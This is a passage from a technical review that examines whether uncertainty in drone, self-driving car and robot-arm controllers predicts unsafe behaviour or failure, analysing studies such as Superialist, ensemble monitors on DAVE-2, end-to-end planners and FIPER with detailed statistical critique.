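1. It takes the heading commands from a five-second window, which contains 25 values. It corrects for the point where the scale wraps round, since a 10-degree turn from 175 degrees gives −175 degrees and would otherwise look like a turn of 350. It then subtracts the window's average, so that a steady flight north looks the same as a steady flight east.
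2. An autoencoder compresses the 25 values and reconstructs them. The average squared difference between the original and reconstructed values is the error.
3. A new window starts every 2.5 seconds, and the detector averages the error over four windows in a row. An ordinary turn at a point on the route can cause a brief peak in the error, and averaging reduces the false alarms that such peaks would cause.
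4. If the average exceeds 0.3, the detector raises an alarm.

Khatiri and colleagues trained the autoencoder on 17,191 windows of ordinary flying. They counted a window as ordinary if the drone stayed more than 3 metres from any obstacle for the 50 seconds after it. The autoencoder therefore reconstructs steady headings and routine turns well, but repeated side-to-side swings badly.

The team chose the threshold from the errors on these training windows. Most were below 0.05, few were above 0.2 and the largest was 0.4. Only 39 windows, from four flights, exceeded 0.3, and when the team inspected those flights, they found that all four were uncertain. Setting the threshold this way required no labels, so the team didn't tune it to the flights they later used to test the detector.

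Because the average covers four overlapping windows spanning 12.5 seconds, a short burst of wavering may not raise it enough to trigger an alarm, and a longer burst may have to continue for several seconds before triggering one.

### How well it predicted uncertainty and danger

Khatiri and colleagues scored the same alarms twice, first against the certainty labels and then against the safety labels.

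| Measure | 189 flights | 542 flights |
|---|---|---|
| Precision for uncertain flights | 90% | 95.7% |
| Recall for uncertain flights | 84.4% | 93.4% |
| Precision for unsafe flights | 43.3% | 74.1% |
| Recall for unsafe flights | 52% | 87% |

Superialist recognised uncertain flights well in both datasets, so heading commands alone contain most of what the raters saw in the plots. It was much less reliable at predicting unsafe flights. On the more varied courses, it raised an alarm in 30 flights, of which 13 were unsafe, and it missed 12 of the 25 unsafe flights. On the other courses, 120 of its 162 alarms were for unsafe flights, and it missed 18 of the 138 unsafe flights. Its false-alarm rate, calculated from these counts, was 10.4% in both datasets.

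When the alarms were right, the first one came on average 50.2 seconds before the drone was within 1 metre of an obstacle in the 189-flight dataset, and 42.4 seconds before in the 542-flight dataset. The drone was then on average 3.45 and 3.72 metres from the nearest obstacle, respectively. MazraehKhatiri (2026), the lead author's doctoral dissertation, *Simulation-Based Testing and Runtime Monitoring for Autonomous Robotic Systems*, specifies that these averages cover only correct predictions. They therefore exclude flights in which the detector missed the danger.

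The average lead time can also be high even when some warnings are short. In one published example, the first alarms came about 90 seconds after take-off, and the drone hovered in a small space and turned repeatedly before entering the unsafe area about 210 seconds later. If four other flights each had a lead time of 10 seconds, the average of the five would still be 50 seconds. In a second example, the lead time before a crash was about 40 seconds. Khatiri and colleagues report that the first signs of uncertainty always came at least a few seconds before the unsafe state. This minimum is more useful than the average for judging whether a drone could stop in time, although the alarm may come later than the first signs.

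Very early alarms count as correct too, but a pilot who receives one may see nothing wrong yet and have to decide how long to keep watching.

### Why 50% and 74% are not strict ceilings

Khatiri and colleagues describe 50% and 74% as upper bounds on the precision with which uncertainty detection can predict unsafe flights. A perfect uncertainty detector, which raises an alarm in every flight that the raters called uncertain and in no others, would have this precision because these figures are the shares of uncertain flights that were unsafe.

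A more selective detector could be more precise. If it raised an alarm for only the 10 of the 189 flights with the most severe wavering, and 9 of those were unsafe, its precision would be 90%. Its recall would fall to 36%, because it would catch only 9 of the 25 unsafe flights. This would work only if more severe wavering meant more danger, and labels that only divide flights into certain and uncertain aren't enough to tell whether it does.

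The corresponding figures for recall are 64% and 89%. A detector could exceed these too if it also reacted to some of the steady but unsafe flights, at the risk of more false alarms. Khatiri and colleagues suggest adding the drone's speed and signals from inside the avoidance software for this reason. The figures show how well uncertainty, as the raters judged it, can predict unsafe flights without grading its severity or combining it with other signals.

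### When unsafe flights are rare

In the labelled data, 13.2% of flights in the set of 189 and 25.5% in the set of 542 were unsafe. Unsafe flights should be much rarer in ordinary operation. Khatiri and colleagues don't estimate how far precision would fall at a lower base rate, but their counts allow a rough estimate.

The likelihood ratio is the share of unsafe flights that were uncertain divided by the share of safe flights that were uncertain. For the 189 flights, it is 64% divided by 9.8%, or 6.6. For the 542, it is 89.1% divided by 10.6%, or 8.4. Learning that a flight is uncertain multiplies the odds that it is unsafe by this ratio. If 1 flight in 1,000 is unsafe, the odds are 1 to 999, and a ratio of 8.4 raises them to 8.4 to 999, which is a probability of about 0.8%. The table applies both ratios to three base rates, assuming a perfect uncertainty detector.

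| Unsafe flights | Precision with a ratio of 6.6 | Precision with a ratio of 8.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 42% | 48% |
| 1 in 100 | 6% | 8% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.7% | 0.8% |

At the lowest of these rates, 100,000 flights would include 100 unsafe ones. Based on the results from the 542 flights, alarms would precede 89 of them, and about 10,600 other alarms would be false. For half of the alarms to be right, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 10.6% to about 0.09%, or one safe flight in 1,100.

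Khatiri and colleagues propose that Superialist alert a remote pilot who may be supervising up to 20 drones, so false alarms would matter. At its measured false-alarm rate of 10.4%, Superialist would alert the pilot unnecessarily on about 2 of every 20 safe flights.

The calculation assumes that the likelihood ratios also hold for ordinary flights, which may not be true. A drone crossing an open field is unlikely to waver, so the false-alarm rate there could be far below 10%. The training data offer some support for this, since only 39 of the 17,191 windows from flying well clear of obstacles exceeded the threshold. If the false-alarm rate fell to 0.1% and recall stayed at 64%, precision would be about 39% even with only 1 unsafe flight in 1,000. But recall could change too, because the failures that remain in ordinary operation may have different causes from those that Surrealist found.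 Measuring either rate would require records of ordinary flights.

### Did the labelling create the link?

The same three people judged both safety and certainty from the same plots, and they knew the hypothesis because they had written the study. They might have been more likely to call a path risky after noticing the drone waver, or might have looked harder for wavering before a collision they could see in the plot. Either tendency would make the safety and certainty labels agree more often than they should. The team could have reduced this problem by having different people make the two judgements and by removing the obstacles from the plots used to judge certainty.

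The definition of uncertainty adds to the concern because its list of possible symptoms ends with "even crashing into nearby obstacles". If raters applied that literally, they would have labelled some flights uncertain because they were unsafe, and the link between uncertainty and unsafe behaviour would be partly true by definition. But the labelling instructions mention only erratic or inconsistent movement, and the raters labelled 24 unsafe flights certain, so they can't have treated every unsafe flight as uncertain.

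Superialist is a partial check, because it received heading commands and no information about collisions or the raters' opinions. Calculations from the published counts show that 43% of the flights it flagged in the 189-flight dataset were unsafe, compared with 7.5% of those it didn't flag. In the 542-flight dataset, the shares were 74% and 4.7%. The link therefore doesn't depend on people judging which flights were uncertain.

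Superialist probably isn't mainly detecting closeness to obstacles. Based on the counts, it failed to flag at least seven of the nine steady but unsafe flights in the 189-flight dataset, and at least eight of the 15 in the other. Closeness might still play some part, because Superialist was trained only on flights far from obstacles and might flag any sharp avoiding turn as abnormal.

The safety labels depend on human judgement. Khatiri and colleagues compared them with a simple rule from earlier work, which classes any flight that comes within 1.5 metres of an obstacle as unsafe. The labels and the rule differed on 9% of the 189 flights and 12% of the 542, mainly because raters had labelled some of these close flights safe. Under the rule, 42 of the 189 flights would be unsafe instead of 25. The share of unsafe flights that were uncertain would then be between 38% and 76%, depending on how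 many of the 17 additional flights were uncertain. The choice of safety rule could therefore matter as much as the choice of courses.

### What the courses and flights can't show

Surrealist selected courses that brought the drone close to obstacles, and for the 189-flight dataset it also selected for variable paths. Neither dataset is a sample of the courses a drone would normally meet, so the rates depend on Surrealist's choice of courses as well as on the drone. In the older dataset, the search kept narrowing the gap between two boxes. A narrow gap also makes this drone waver, which may be why the link was stronger there.

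A narrow gap could therefore cause both uncertainty and danger, and the published rates don't separate the gap's effect from that of uncertainty. The data could separate them, because each course has about nine or ten flights. If wavering flights were unsafe more often than steady flights on the same course, the layout couldn't explain the difference. Khatiri and colleagues instead report rates pooled across all courses.

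A simple distance alarm would also have been a useful comparison. The drone normally stayed more than 3.5 metres from obstacles when a course posed no difficulty, and Superialist's first correct alarms came at average distances of 3.45 and 3.72 metres. An alarm that sounded whenever the drone came within 3.5 metres might have given about as much warning. It would probably have sounded in many safe flights too, and only a test of both alarms on the same flights could show which was better.

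Repeated flights also affect the confidence intervals. Their formula treats each flight as independent, but the 189 flights came from 21 courses and the 542 from 53. Nine flights past the same two boxes provide less information than nine flights past different ones, and neighbouring courses in a search often differ only slightly. The true margins of error are therefore probably wider than the published ones, especially for the 189 flights.

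The study tested a narrow range of conditions. Every flight was simulated, without wind, and followed a mission with three waypoints and two box-shaped obstacles. The obstacles didn't move, because PX4-Avoidance isn't designed for complex scenes with moving obstacles. Wind could make a drone's path waver while its commands stay consistent, or push a drone into an obstacle even when its decision uncertainty is low. Khatiri and colleagues acknowledge these limits and plan tests with wind, moving obstacles and real drones.

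PX4's developers have also withdrawn the software because the code was hard to maintain and extend. The project's documentation page, *Path Planning Interface*, warns that obstacle avoidance in missions is no longer supported and "should not be used in any PX4 version". The results describe one discontinued planner with little memory and a single camera, though its withdrawal doesn't invalidate them. A planner that remembers more of its surroundings might waver less and fail in different ways.

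### Follow-up work

In the closest follow-up, *Uncertainty-Guided Label Rebalancing for CPS Safety Monitoring*, Ayotunde, Xu and colleagues (2026) reused the same flights. They divided all 1,498 training and test flights into 77,254 short windows and labelled a window unsafe if the drone came within 1.5 metres of an obstacle at any point in it. This fixed rule replaced the raters' judgement of safety.

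They then measured the correlation between uncertainty and danger, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. It was 0.885 when humans labelled the uncertainty and 0.449 when a neural network estimated it from the drone's heading and position. The same kind of correlation, calculated from Khatiri and colleagues' counts of whole flights, is 0.49 for the 189 flights and 0.74 for the 542. A moderate link remains when a computer estimates the uncertainty and a fixed distance defines the danger. Part of this link may come from the position data, because on a fixed route the drone's location can itself indicate that obstacles are near.

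Ayotunde and colleagues also tested whether uncertainty improves a prediction made from other data. They trained a network to recognise unsafe windows from heading and position, and it reached an AUC of 0.939. Adding the uncertainty score as an input raised the AUC to 0.958 and recall from 49.8% to 52.0%, while precision fell slightly. The improvement was small, perhaps because the score came from the same movements already included in the network's input.

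Using the uncertainty score during training helped more. The training data had about 76 safe windows for every unsafe one, so the network had few unsafe examples to learn from. Ayotunde and colleagues randomly selected some of the safe windows with unusually high uncertainty and relabelled them as unsafe. A network trained on the altered labels caught 81.4% of unsafe windows in the unaltered test data, with a precision of 79.2% and an AUC of 0.972. It outperformed 14 other predictors, including a version of Superialist adapted to single windows.

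However, that comparison doesn't test early warning. The network classifies a window as unsafe if the drone is too close to an obstacle during that window, so a correct classification may come after the danger has begun. Superialist's designers wanted it to warn well before that point. The result shows that uncertainty can help a network learn to recognise danger, but the study of whole flights is still better evidence about lead time.

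In a second test, Ayotunde and colleagues used recordings of a real four-legged robot walking through a forest, where the unsafe event was getting stuck. Estimated uncertainty had a correlation of 0.517 with danger, but adding the uncertainty score as an input didn't improve prediction (AUC 0.684 with it, 0.686 without). Altering the training labels helped again, raising the AUC to 0.806. This test provides little evidence about decision uncertainty, because a person was steering the robot and the researchers defined uncertainty as unusually strong horizontal acceleration. Tripping over a log can cause such acceleration even when there is no uncertainty about where to go.

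In *Symmetry-Aware Surrogate-Assisted Testing of UAVs*, Shrinah, Bennett and Eder (2026) tested the same avoidance software without measuring uncertainty. They generated 2,716 random two-obstacle courses and simulated a flight on each. The drone came within 1.5 metres of an obstacle on about 10% of them, compared with 22% of the 189 flights and 37% of the 542 in the drone study. Close approaches were therefore common even without a search for difficult courses, although these courses also placed obstacles near the route on purpose.

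Shrinah and colleagues used the results to train a network that predicts, before takeoff, how close the drone will come to an obstacle, using only the size, position and rotation of the two boxes. On courses selected because the network predicted danger, the drone came within 1.5 metres of an obstacle 42% of the time. Going from 10% to 42% multiplies the odds by about 6.5, close to the ratios of 6.6 and 8.4 for uncertainty. The comparison is rough, because the definitions of danger differ and the network could select the most extreme courses from a large number of candidates. Still, it suggests that the layout alone can be about as informative as the drone's uncertainty, which makes the missing test of whether uncertainty adds anything to the layout more important. A drone in flight can't see the whole layout in advance, so uncertainty might remain useful even if it adds little to a complete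 map.

In tests with the robotics company ANYbotics, MazraehKhatiri also informally observed ANYmal, a four-legged inspection robot, hesitating or moving erratically in some narrow gaps. Like the drone, ANYmal uses one program to choose the route and another to carry out the movements, so a detector could read its commands in the same way. MazraehKhatiri proposes training a detector on ANYmal's ordinary commands, but leaves that experiment to future work.

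## Experiments with simulated cars

The drone's planner has no neural network, so Khatiri and colleagues could look for uncertainty only in its commands. In experiments with simulated cars, a neural network usually steers, and researchers can measure its uncertainty with dropout or an ensemble. Between 2018 and 2024, such experiments gave the hypothesis some of its strongest support, but most of them used a small network that kept a single car on an empty road. In 2025 and 2026, researchers tested larger systems that plan a path through traffic, and the usual measures of uncertainty predicted collisions poorly.

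### Early experiments

In 2018, Michelmore and colleagues trained two steering networks and tested them at about 15 miles per hour in a simulator from the education company Udacity. One network returned a single steering angle, and its car crashed about twice a lap. The other chose among intervals of angles, and its car averaged no more than one crash a lap.

They first checked whether uncertainty was higher when the steering was wrong. They drew the chosen angle on 200 camera images and judged by eye whether a car that kept going in that direction for about three seconds would leave the road. Variance in the single-angle network identified the unsafe angles only slightly better than guessing, with an AUC of 0.64. Mutual information in the network that chose among intervals reached an AUC of 0.77.

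The researchers then let the cars drive until they crashed and examined the seconds before each crash. Mutual information peaked between 1.17 and 5.17 seconds before the recorded crashes, and its value three seconds beforehand best predicted a crash. With a threshold chosen for that interval, it correctly predicted 73% of crashes, but it also exceeded the threshold at 28% of ordinary moments.

That false-positive rate is too high for a practical alarm. If 1 moment in 100 came three seconds before a crash, precision would be less than 3%.

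The evidence on lead time is also limited. Michelmore and colleagues give details of only five crashes and don't report the total. In those five, mutual information first crossed the threshold between 3.5 and 7.5 seconds before the crash. But the simulator sent about six images a second, so there were about 40 chances to cross it in seven seconds. If more than a quarter of ordinary moments are above the threshold, a crossing in that time may be a coincidence. The peaks are no easier to use, because a monitor can't identify one until the value has started to fall.

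In their later study, Michelmore and colleagues moved to CARLA, a more realistic simulator, and measured how often a car stayed safe for a whole manoeuvre. Their controllers were Bayesian neural networks, whose weights have probability distributions instead of fixed values. To estimate a controller's probabilistic safety, they simulated the same scenario many times and counted the safe runs. The number of runs n depends on the margin of error θ and on γ, the accepted probability that the true value lies outside that margin:

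n > (1/2θ²) ln(2/γ)

For a margin of 5 percentage points and a γ of 5%, this requires 738 runs.

Michelmore and colleagues compared three ways of approximating the distribution of the controller's weights. Across several kinds of weather, a car entering a roundabout stayed within its safety boundaries in 91% of runs with variational inference, which fits a bell curve to each weight, 77% with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which draws many sets of weights by random sampling, and 58% with dropout. Only the dropout controller had a perfect score in the weather it had trained in, but it failed badly in rain. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo gave the widest spread of steering angles, and the researchers attribute many of its departures from the safe area to that spread. A controller with higher uncertainty is therefore not necessarily safer.

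One experiment tested the link between uncertainty and collisions with a stationary vehicle 40 metres ahead of the car. In unfamiliar conditions, the car hit the vehicle in essentially every run with one controller. A new rule then slowed the car when its decision confidence fell below 70% or its mutual information rose above 0.45, and stopped it when confidence fell below 60%. The share of safe runs rose from 0% to 90%. In familiar conditions, the car completed every run safely without stopping to ask for help.

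Uncertainty rose early enough to be useful in this scenario. But Michelmore and colleagues set the thresholds after seeing how uncertainty changed as the car approached the obstacle, and they didn't report a test on a different kind of hazard. They also didn't compare the rule with one that brakes at a fixed distance, which might have prevented just as many collisions.

### A comparison on 265 failures

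By 2024, researchers had several monitors to choose from. SelfOracle measures novelty using the reconstruction error of an autoencoder trained on images of sunny driving. ThirdEye converts attention maps, which show how much each part of an image influences the steering network, into scores. Grewal and colleagues compared both monitors with dropout and ensembles on 265 failures in which a car left its track in the Udacity simulator.

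The cars used DAVE-2, the NVIDIA steering network that Michelmore and colleagues had also adapted, and drove at 30 miles per hour. The failures came from three sets of drives:

- 21 laps in extreme conditions, such as night, heavy snow or fog, for a network that had learned only from sunny images
- 30 laps in milder rain, fog and snow, without large changes in brightness
- laps in sunny weather by deliberately faulty networks, which imitated mistakes that developers make in training

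To set an alarm threshold, Grewal and colleagues recorded a fault-free network's uncertainty on sunny laps and took the highest score in each short window of time. They fitted a Gamma distribution, a curve with a long upper tail, to these scores and set the threshold at a chosen percentile. For the ensembles they used the 99.9th percentile, at which about 1 sunny window in 1,000 should cause a false alarm.

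A conformal threshold with the same false-alarm rate would need at least 999 windows. A fitted curve can work with fewer, but its true false-alarm rate depends on how well the curve describes scores that are rare or absent in the recordings.

Grewal and colleagues checked for alarms at 1, 2 and 3 seconds before each failure. Earlier research had found that three seconds was enough to avoid a failure at this speed. The table gives precision and recall averaged over the three intervals.

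| Monitor | Extreme weather: precision / recall | Milder weather: precision / recall | Faulty networks: precision / recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout, 32 passes | 22% / 96% | 26% / 83% | 63% / 95% |
| Ensemble of 5 | 42% / 100% | 91% / 89% | 100% / 92% |
| Ensemble of 10 | 42% / 100% | 96% / 92% | 100% / 95% |
| Ensemble of 50 | 100% / 100% | 91% / 90% | 98% / 93% |
| SelfOracle | 72% / 95% | 44% / 84% | 65% / 57% |
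| ThirdEye | 19% / 94% | 12% / 75% | 43% / 95% |

Ensembles were the best monitors overall, and they ran quickly. An ensemble of five networks took 2.5 milliseconds per image, compared with 13.6 for 32 dropout passes and 12.8 for SelfOracle. DAVE-2 is only about 4.7 megabytes, so several copies fit easily on one computer. Running several copies of a modern driving system would take far more computing resources.

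According to the study's abstract, ensembles detected most failures "without any false alarms", even with relatively few networks. This is true of the small ensembles on the faulty networks, but in extreme weather 58% of their alarms were false (a precision of 42%). Only the ensemble of 50 had no false alarms in extreme weather, and Grewal and colleagues consider 50 networks impractical for a real car.

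The study's main score partly hides this problem. The F₃ score combines precision P and recall R and gives recall much more weight:

F₃ = 10PR / (9P + R)

A monitor with 100% recall and 42% precision still has an F₃ of about 87%. Grewal and colleagues chose F₃ because a missed failure is more dangerous than a false alarm. That is reasonable for comparing monitors, but a driver who has to respond to every alarm would care more about precision.

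The figures are also somewhat optimistic, because each monitor's results are for the percentile that worked best on these same failures. Warnings were also less reliable further ahead of a failure. In milder weather, the ensemble of five gave an alarm one second before every failure but three seconds before only 70% of them.

### Recognising danger or recognising snow

A network that has seen only sunny roads may be uncertain about every image of snow, whether or not the car is about to leave the track. Suppose a monitor raises an alarm whenever it is snowing, and the snowy drives contain 20 windows that come before a failure and 480 that don't. The monitor catches every failure, but its precision is 4% if researchers count false alarms in the snow and 100% if they count them only on sunny drives, where it never raises an alarm.

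The source of the false alarms therefore matters a great deal, but Grewal and colleagues describe it in two ways. In their method section they write that false alarms come from sunny drives, but in their results section they describe precision as "measured in anomalous conditions". If the false alarms came from sunny drives, the small ensembles raised more false alarms than correct ones, although the threshold should have allowed only about one false alarm per 1,000 windows. If they came from bad weather, the small ensembles were poor at distinguishing safe from unsafe driving in snow. The perfect result for the ensemble of 50 is impressive only if its safe drives included bad weather.

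SelfOracle's results suggest that novelty explains part of the success in extreme weather. SelfOracle does not consider the steering decision, yet its precision in those conditions was 72%, well above that of the small ensembles.

The faulty networks provide better evidence because they failed in familiar sunshine, so weather can't account for the difference between SelfOracle and the ensemble of ten. SelfOracle caught 82% of these failures one second ahead but only 41% three seconds ahead, perhaps because the view looked normal until the car neared the edge of the road. The ensemble still caught 87% three seconds ahead, with no false alarms.

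Even so, the experiment may not have measured the uncertainty of the network that failed. Grewal and colleagues reused recordings of earlier drives and had to retrain DAVE-2 to measure uncertainty. The ensemble members were sound networks that could drive several laps without an error. It appears that these competent networks disagreed in scenes where a different, faulty network was about to leave the track. A car could use such a group to check its own controller. But this result would not show that the uncertainty of a confidently wrong controller gives any warning.

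The task was also much simpler than driving in traffic, because DAVE-2 only had to follow a closed track with no other vehicles, pedestrians or junctions. Grewal and colleagues left urban driving and systems with separate perception and planning modules to future work.

### Systems that drive in traffic

An end-to-end planner turns camera images, and sometimes laser measurements, into a path for the next few seconds. Unlike DAVE-2, many such planners also detect other road users and predict where they will go. *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Xiong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether uncertainty about the car's own path predicts collisions in planners of this kind.

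The researchers used nuScenes, a collection of recorded drives in real traffic. A planner proposes a path at each moment but doesn't control the car, so the researchers can compare the path with what the other road users went on to do. They counted a collision if the path came within 1 metre of another road user during the next three seconds, which happened for 7% to 8% of paths. They also used NeuroNCAP, a simulator in which the planner does control the car, and the car meets a vehicle that is stationary, oncoming or approaching from the side.

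Xiong and colleagues measured uncertainty as the spread of the planned path's endpoint over either several dropout passes or an ensemble of five planners. They compared it with a rule that checks whether the planned path overlaps the planner's predictions for other road users. They also built RiskMonitor-G, a small network trained to predict collisions from the planner's internal data and the predicted distances between the car and other road users. The table gives the AUC of each signal for two planners, UniAD and VAD.

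| Signal | UniAD, recorded drives | VAD, recorded drives | UniAD, simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread over dropout passes | 0.64 | not tested | 0.50 |
| Spread over ensemble | 0.60 | 0.63 | not tested |
| Overlap with predicted road users | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| RiskMonitor-G | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.87 |

In the simulator, dropout uncertainty predicted collisions no better than guessing. The simulated drives came from only 14 scenes, so the 95% confidence interval is wide (0.41 to 0.63) and a weak link is still possible. On recorded drives, dropout uncertainty was linked to collisions, but a simple geometric rule predicted them much better.

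A likely reason is that the spread of the car's own path measures how many routes the car might take, not whether they are clear. A planner might assign high confidence to a path that runs into a bus it hasn't detected. Undetected objects were involved in 11% to 21% of the collisions on recorded drives, depending on the planner. Leaving an empty track is different because the view changes as the car drifts towards the edge, which may be enough to make an ensemble's members disagree.

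The ensembles in this test were also less varied than those in the DAVE-2 study. To save computation, Xiong and colleagues retrained only the later parts of each planner. All five members shared one object detector, so they could not disagree about a bus that it missed. Dropout was similarly limited, with a rate of 10% in one part of the planning module. Five planners with independently trained object detectors might predict collisions better, but they would take much more computation to train and run. The result is therefore evidence against the versions of these methods that need less computation, which are the ones a car could most easily use.

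Combining an ensemble with the geometric rule made little difference. When each of the five members checked its own path against its own predictions and the members voted, the AUC rose from 0.79 to 0.82 for UniAD and fell from 0.72 to 0.70 for VAD.

RiskMonitor-G was much better than the uncertainty measures, but it is still far from a practical alarm. Xiong and colleagues grouped consecutive dangerous moments into episodes so that each hazard counted once. With one false alarm every two minutes, RiskMonitor-G detected 34% to 54% of episodes across four planners. Detecting 71% to 84% required a false alarm every 30 seconds.

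### What the most uncertain moments contain

In *Using Ensemble Diffusion to Estimate Uncertainty for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Wintel, Høeg and colleagues (2025) examined what was happening when a planner was most uncertain. Their planner, EnDfuser, turns random noise into 128 possible paths for each set of sensor readings. They measured uncertainty as the variance of the speeds those paths imply, because the benchmark fixes the route and the planner mostly chooses speed.

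The researchers ran EnDfuser through 36 routes in CARLA and inspected the 100 moments with the highest variance. The car was interacting with other traffic in 83 of them, often while changing lanes or crossing a junction. In the other 17, they could see no clear reason for the uncertainty. Seven of the 100 moments involved a collision, and nine more involved other unsafe behaviour, such as cutting across traffic or stopping for no reason. As an alarm for unsafe behaviour, uncertainty therefore had a precision of 16% at this very strict threshold.

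Collisions are rare even for this planner. Its published collision rate and average speed imply about one every ten minutes, so a random ten-second stretch would contain one less than 2% of the time. The precision for collisions was 7%, so the most uncertain moments were probably several times as dangerous as average. But the same rates imply 55 to 60 collisions over all the routes, so about seven in eight happened outside the 100 moments.

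Much of EnDfuser's uncertainty seems to be aleatoric, since nobody can know exactly what another driver will do. This uncertainty indicates a demanding situation, most of which a competent driver gets through safely. Wintel and colleagues also found dangerous situations that the planner failed to anticipate, possibly because its training data contained too few examples. When they made the car brake at high variance, its driving score rose from 76.4 to 78.1 on one benchmark and fell from 62.6 to 61.9 on another. Both changes were smaller than the usual variation between runs.

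Entropy might do better than variance, as Wintel and colleagues suggest, because the possible speeds sometimes form separate groups. In *Centaur*, Sima, Chitta and colleagues (2025) designed an entropy measure for Hydra-MDP, a planner that scores each of 8,192 possible paths. Ordinary entropy works badly here because neighbouring paths are almost identical and get almost the same score. Sima and colleagues therefore sample the paths, sort them into five directions from sharp left to sharp right, add up the scores in each direction and calculate the entropy of the five totals.

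They report that this measure, Cluster Entropy, can identify situations in which the planner will fail. It was much less useful for deciding when to replace the planned path with a cautious fallback. Using the fallback when entropy was high raised the share of scenes with no at-fault collision from 98.4% to 99.7%, but lowered the car's average progress score from 86.5 to 8.2 out of 100. A scene can lose at most 100 points, so the fallback must have replaced the plan in more than three-quarters of scenes. A threshold crossed that often can't do much to separate dangerous scenes from ordinary ones. Three other uncertainty measures gave similar results, so the choice of threshold may have mattered more than the choice of measure.

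### Whether a monitor needs to look inside the model

The geometric rule in Xiong and colleagues' tests used only the planner's outputs, and other studies have found that methods using such external information are hard to outperform. *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (Naziri, Lambertenghi and colleagues, 2026) compared SelfOracle with Foresee, a program that extrapolates the movements of the car and nearby road users to find near misses. The aim was to test driving systems rather than to warn a driver. The researchers used each method to pick the riskiest parts of a crash-free simulation, then replayed those parts with small changes, such as a different model of car nearby, to see whether a collision followed.

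With InterFuser, a system that combines cameras and laser measurements, the parts that Foresee chose led to about 94 collisions, compared with 65 for SelfOracle and 33 for a random choice. With a similar system called TransFuser, the numbers were 28, 23 and 21, so SelfOracle was barely better than a random choice. SelfOracle had done well in extreme weather on the Udacity track, but the weather in these simulations was ordinary and the danger came from other road users, a kind of danger that unfamiliar images predict poorly.

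In *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*, Advani, Hogale and Kumar (2026) directly tested whether a planner's internal data add anything to what is visible from outside. They trained one monitor on the internal data of the planner VAD and another on the car's motion, its driving instruction and VAD's planned path. Both were trained to predict when the planned path would differ by more than 2 metres, on average, from the path a human driver took.

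The external information gave an AUC of 0.924, compared with 0.868 for the internal data, and combining the two produced no clear improvement over the external information alone. Without this comparison, the internal data's score would have looked like strong evidence that the planner's internal state contains a warning. The comparison slightly favoured the external monitor, because Advani and colleagues calculated the error from the same planned path that the monitor received. They therefore repeated it for other failures, such as coming too close to another road user or touching the edge of the road, which depend on surroundings that the external monitor had no data on. The internal data again added nothing measurable.

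The same pattern appeared in LaneSegNet, a network that draws a map of the lanes around a car. A monitor that used the network's internal data predicted inaccurate maps with an AUC of 0.780, while one that used only the finished map reached 0.825.

Their monitors learned from examples of failure and did not use dropout or ensembles, so these results don't rule out a contribution from decision uncertainty. In 2018, Michelmore and colleagues reported an AUC of 0.77 for mutual information. The monitors' results make such a figure much harder to interpret without a comparison, because the car's speed and planned path might have predicted the same errors just as well.

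## Experiments with robot arms and learned control policies

Researchers have compared more warning signals on robot arms than on simulated cars, often testing eight or more on the same recordings. In these tests, uncertainty usually predicts failure better than chance, and sometimes better than novelty. The best monitors trained on recorded failures usually do better still.

Almost all of these experiments measure task failure, so they don't directly test the hypothesis about unsafe states.

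### When several actions are right

Roboticists call the network that controls a robot its policy. Developers train many policies by imitation learning, in which the network learns to imitate people's demonstrations of a task. If some people lift a mug by its handle and others grasp it from above, a well-trained policy may plan either movement from the same camera image. The variance among its sampled plans is then high, even though either plan would work.

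Römer, Kobras and colleagues observe that the options in such tasks are usually distinct, as when a robot chooses which object to pick up first. Each plan from a competent policy should then clearly belong to one option, which is why they prefer entropy to variance. The argument is weaker when the good options form a continuous range. For example, a robot can grasp a cloth at many points along its edge, so even a competent policy's plans might spread widely and have high entropy.

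### How FIPER works

Römer, Kobras and colleagues built a monitor called FIPER (Failure Prediction at Runtime) on the idea that a robot about to fail is usually in an unfamiliar situation and also unsure what to do. FIPER repeats five steps each time the robot plans a new stretch of movement:

1. It measures novelty. The policy converts its camera images and joint readings into a list of numbers, called an embedding, before it plans anything. FIPER applies random network distillation to this embedding, using a copying network trained on successful runs. The novelty score is the copying network's error.
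2. It measures uncertainty. The policy plans many movements from the same observation. For each future time step, FIPER sorts the planned hand positions into bins and calculates their entropy. The sum over all the steps is the action-chunk entropy.
3. It adds up each score over a sliding window of recent plans, so that one odd moment doesn't trigger an alarm.
4. It compares each sum with its own threshold. The thresholds can change during a run, because both scores tend to be lowest at the start.
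5. It raises an alarm only if both sums exceed their thresholds at the same time.

Measuring novelty in the embedding has two advantages over comparing raw images. Differences in the embedding are more likely to affect what the robot does, and the copying network can learn from a few dozen runs because the policy has already extracted the useful features. Calculating entropy separately for each time step saves computation, because the number of possible complete movements grows exponentially with their length and estimating their entropy directly would require far too many samples.

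Requiring both signals is meant to reduce false alarms. A policy may handle an unfamiliar block well, and it may be briefly uncertain during a successful run because the people who demonstrated the task did it in different ways.

### What FIPER predicted

Römer, Kobras and colleagues tested FIPER on three simulated tasks and two physical ones. In simulation, the robot pushed blocks into boxes of matching colours, stacked three blocks, or pushed a T-shaped object into position. In the physical tasks, an arm folded a rope into a pretzel shape and a wheeled robot pushed a chair to a target. To provoke failures, they changed conditions such as the size of the blocks and the starting shape of the rope. They trained and calibrated the monitors on 50 successful runs for each simulated task and 10 for each physical one.

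The main measure was balanced accuracy, the average of recall and the share of successful runs without an alarm. Guessing gives 50%. The table shows balanced accuracy averaged over the five tasks and the time of the first alarm in correctly flagged runs, as a share of the maximum run length.

| Monitor | What it measures | Balanced accuracy | First correct alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| FIPER | Novelty and action-chunk entropy | 78% | 30% |
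| Action-chunk entropy alone | Uncertainty | 74% | 25% |
| logpZO | Novelty | 69% | 35% |
| STAC | Consistency of successive plans | 68% | 42% |
| FIPER's novelty score alone | Novelty | 67% | 18% |
| RND-A | Reliability of planned actions | 62% | 34% |
| PCA-kmeans | Novelty | 61% | 9% |

PCA-kmeans, which measures how far an embedding is from clusters of familiar ones, gave early warnings only because it raised alarms too readily, with false alarms in 76% of successful runs.

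Uncertainty alone beat FIPER's own novelty score on four of the five tasks and tied with it on the chair task. Compared with logpZO, uncertainty was more accurate on block stacking, the T-shaped object and the rope, but less accurate on block sorting (65% against 67%) and the chair (80% against 92%). Combining uncertainty with novelty raised accuracy on the chair to 96%.

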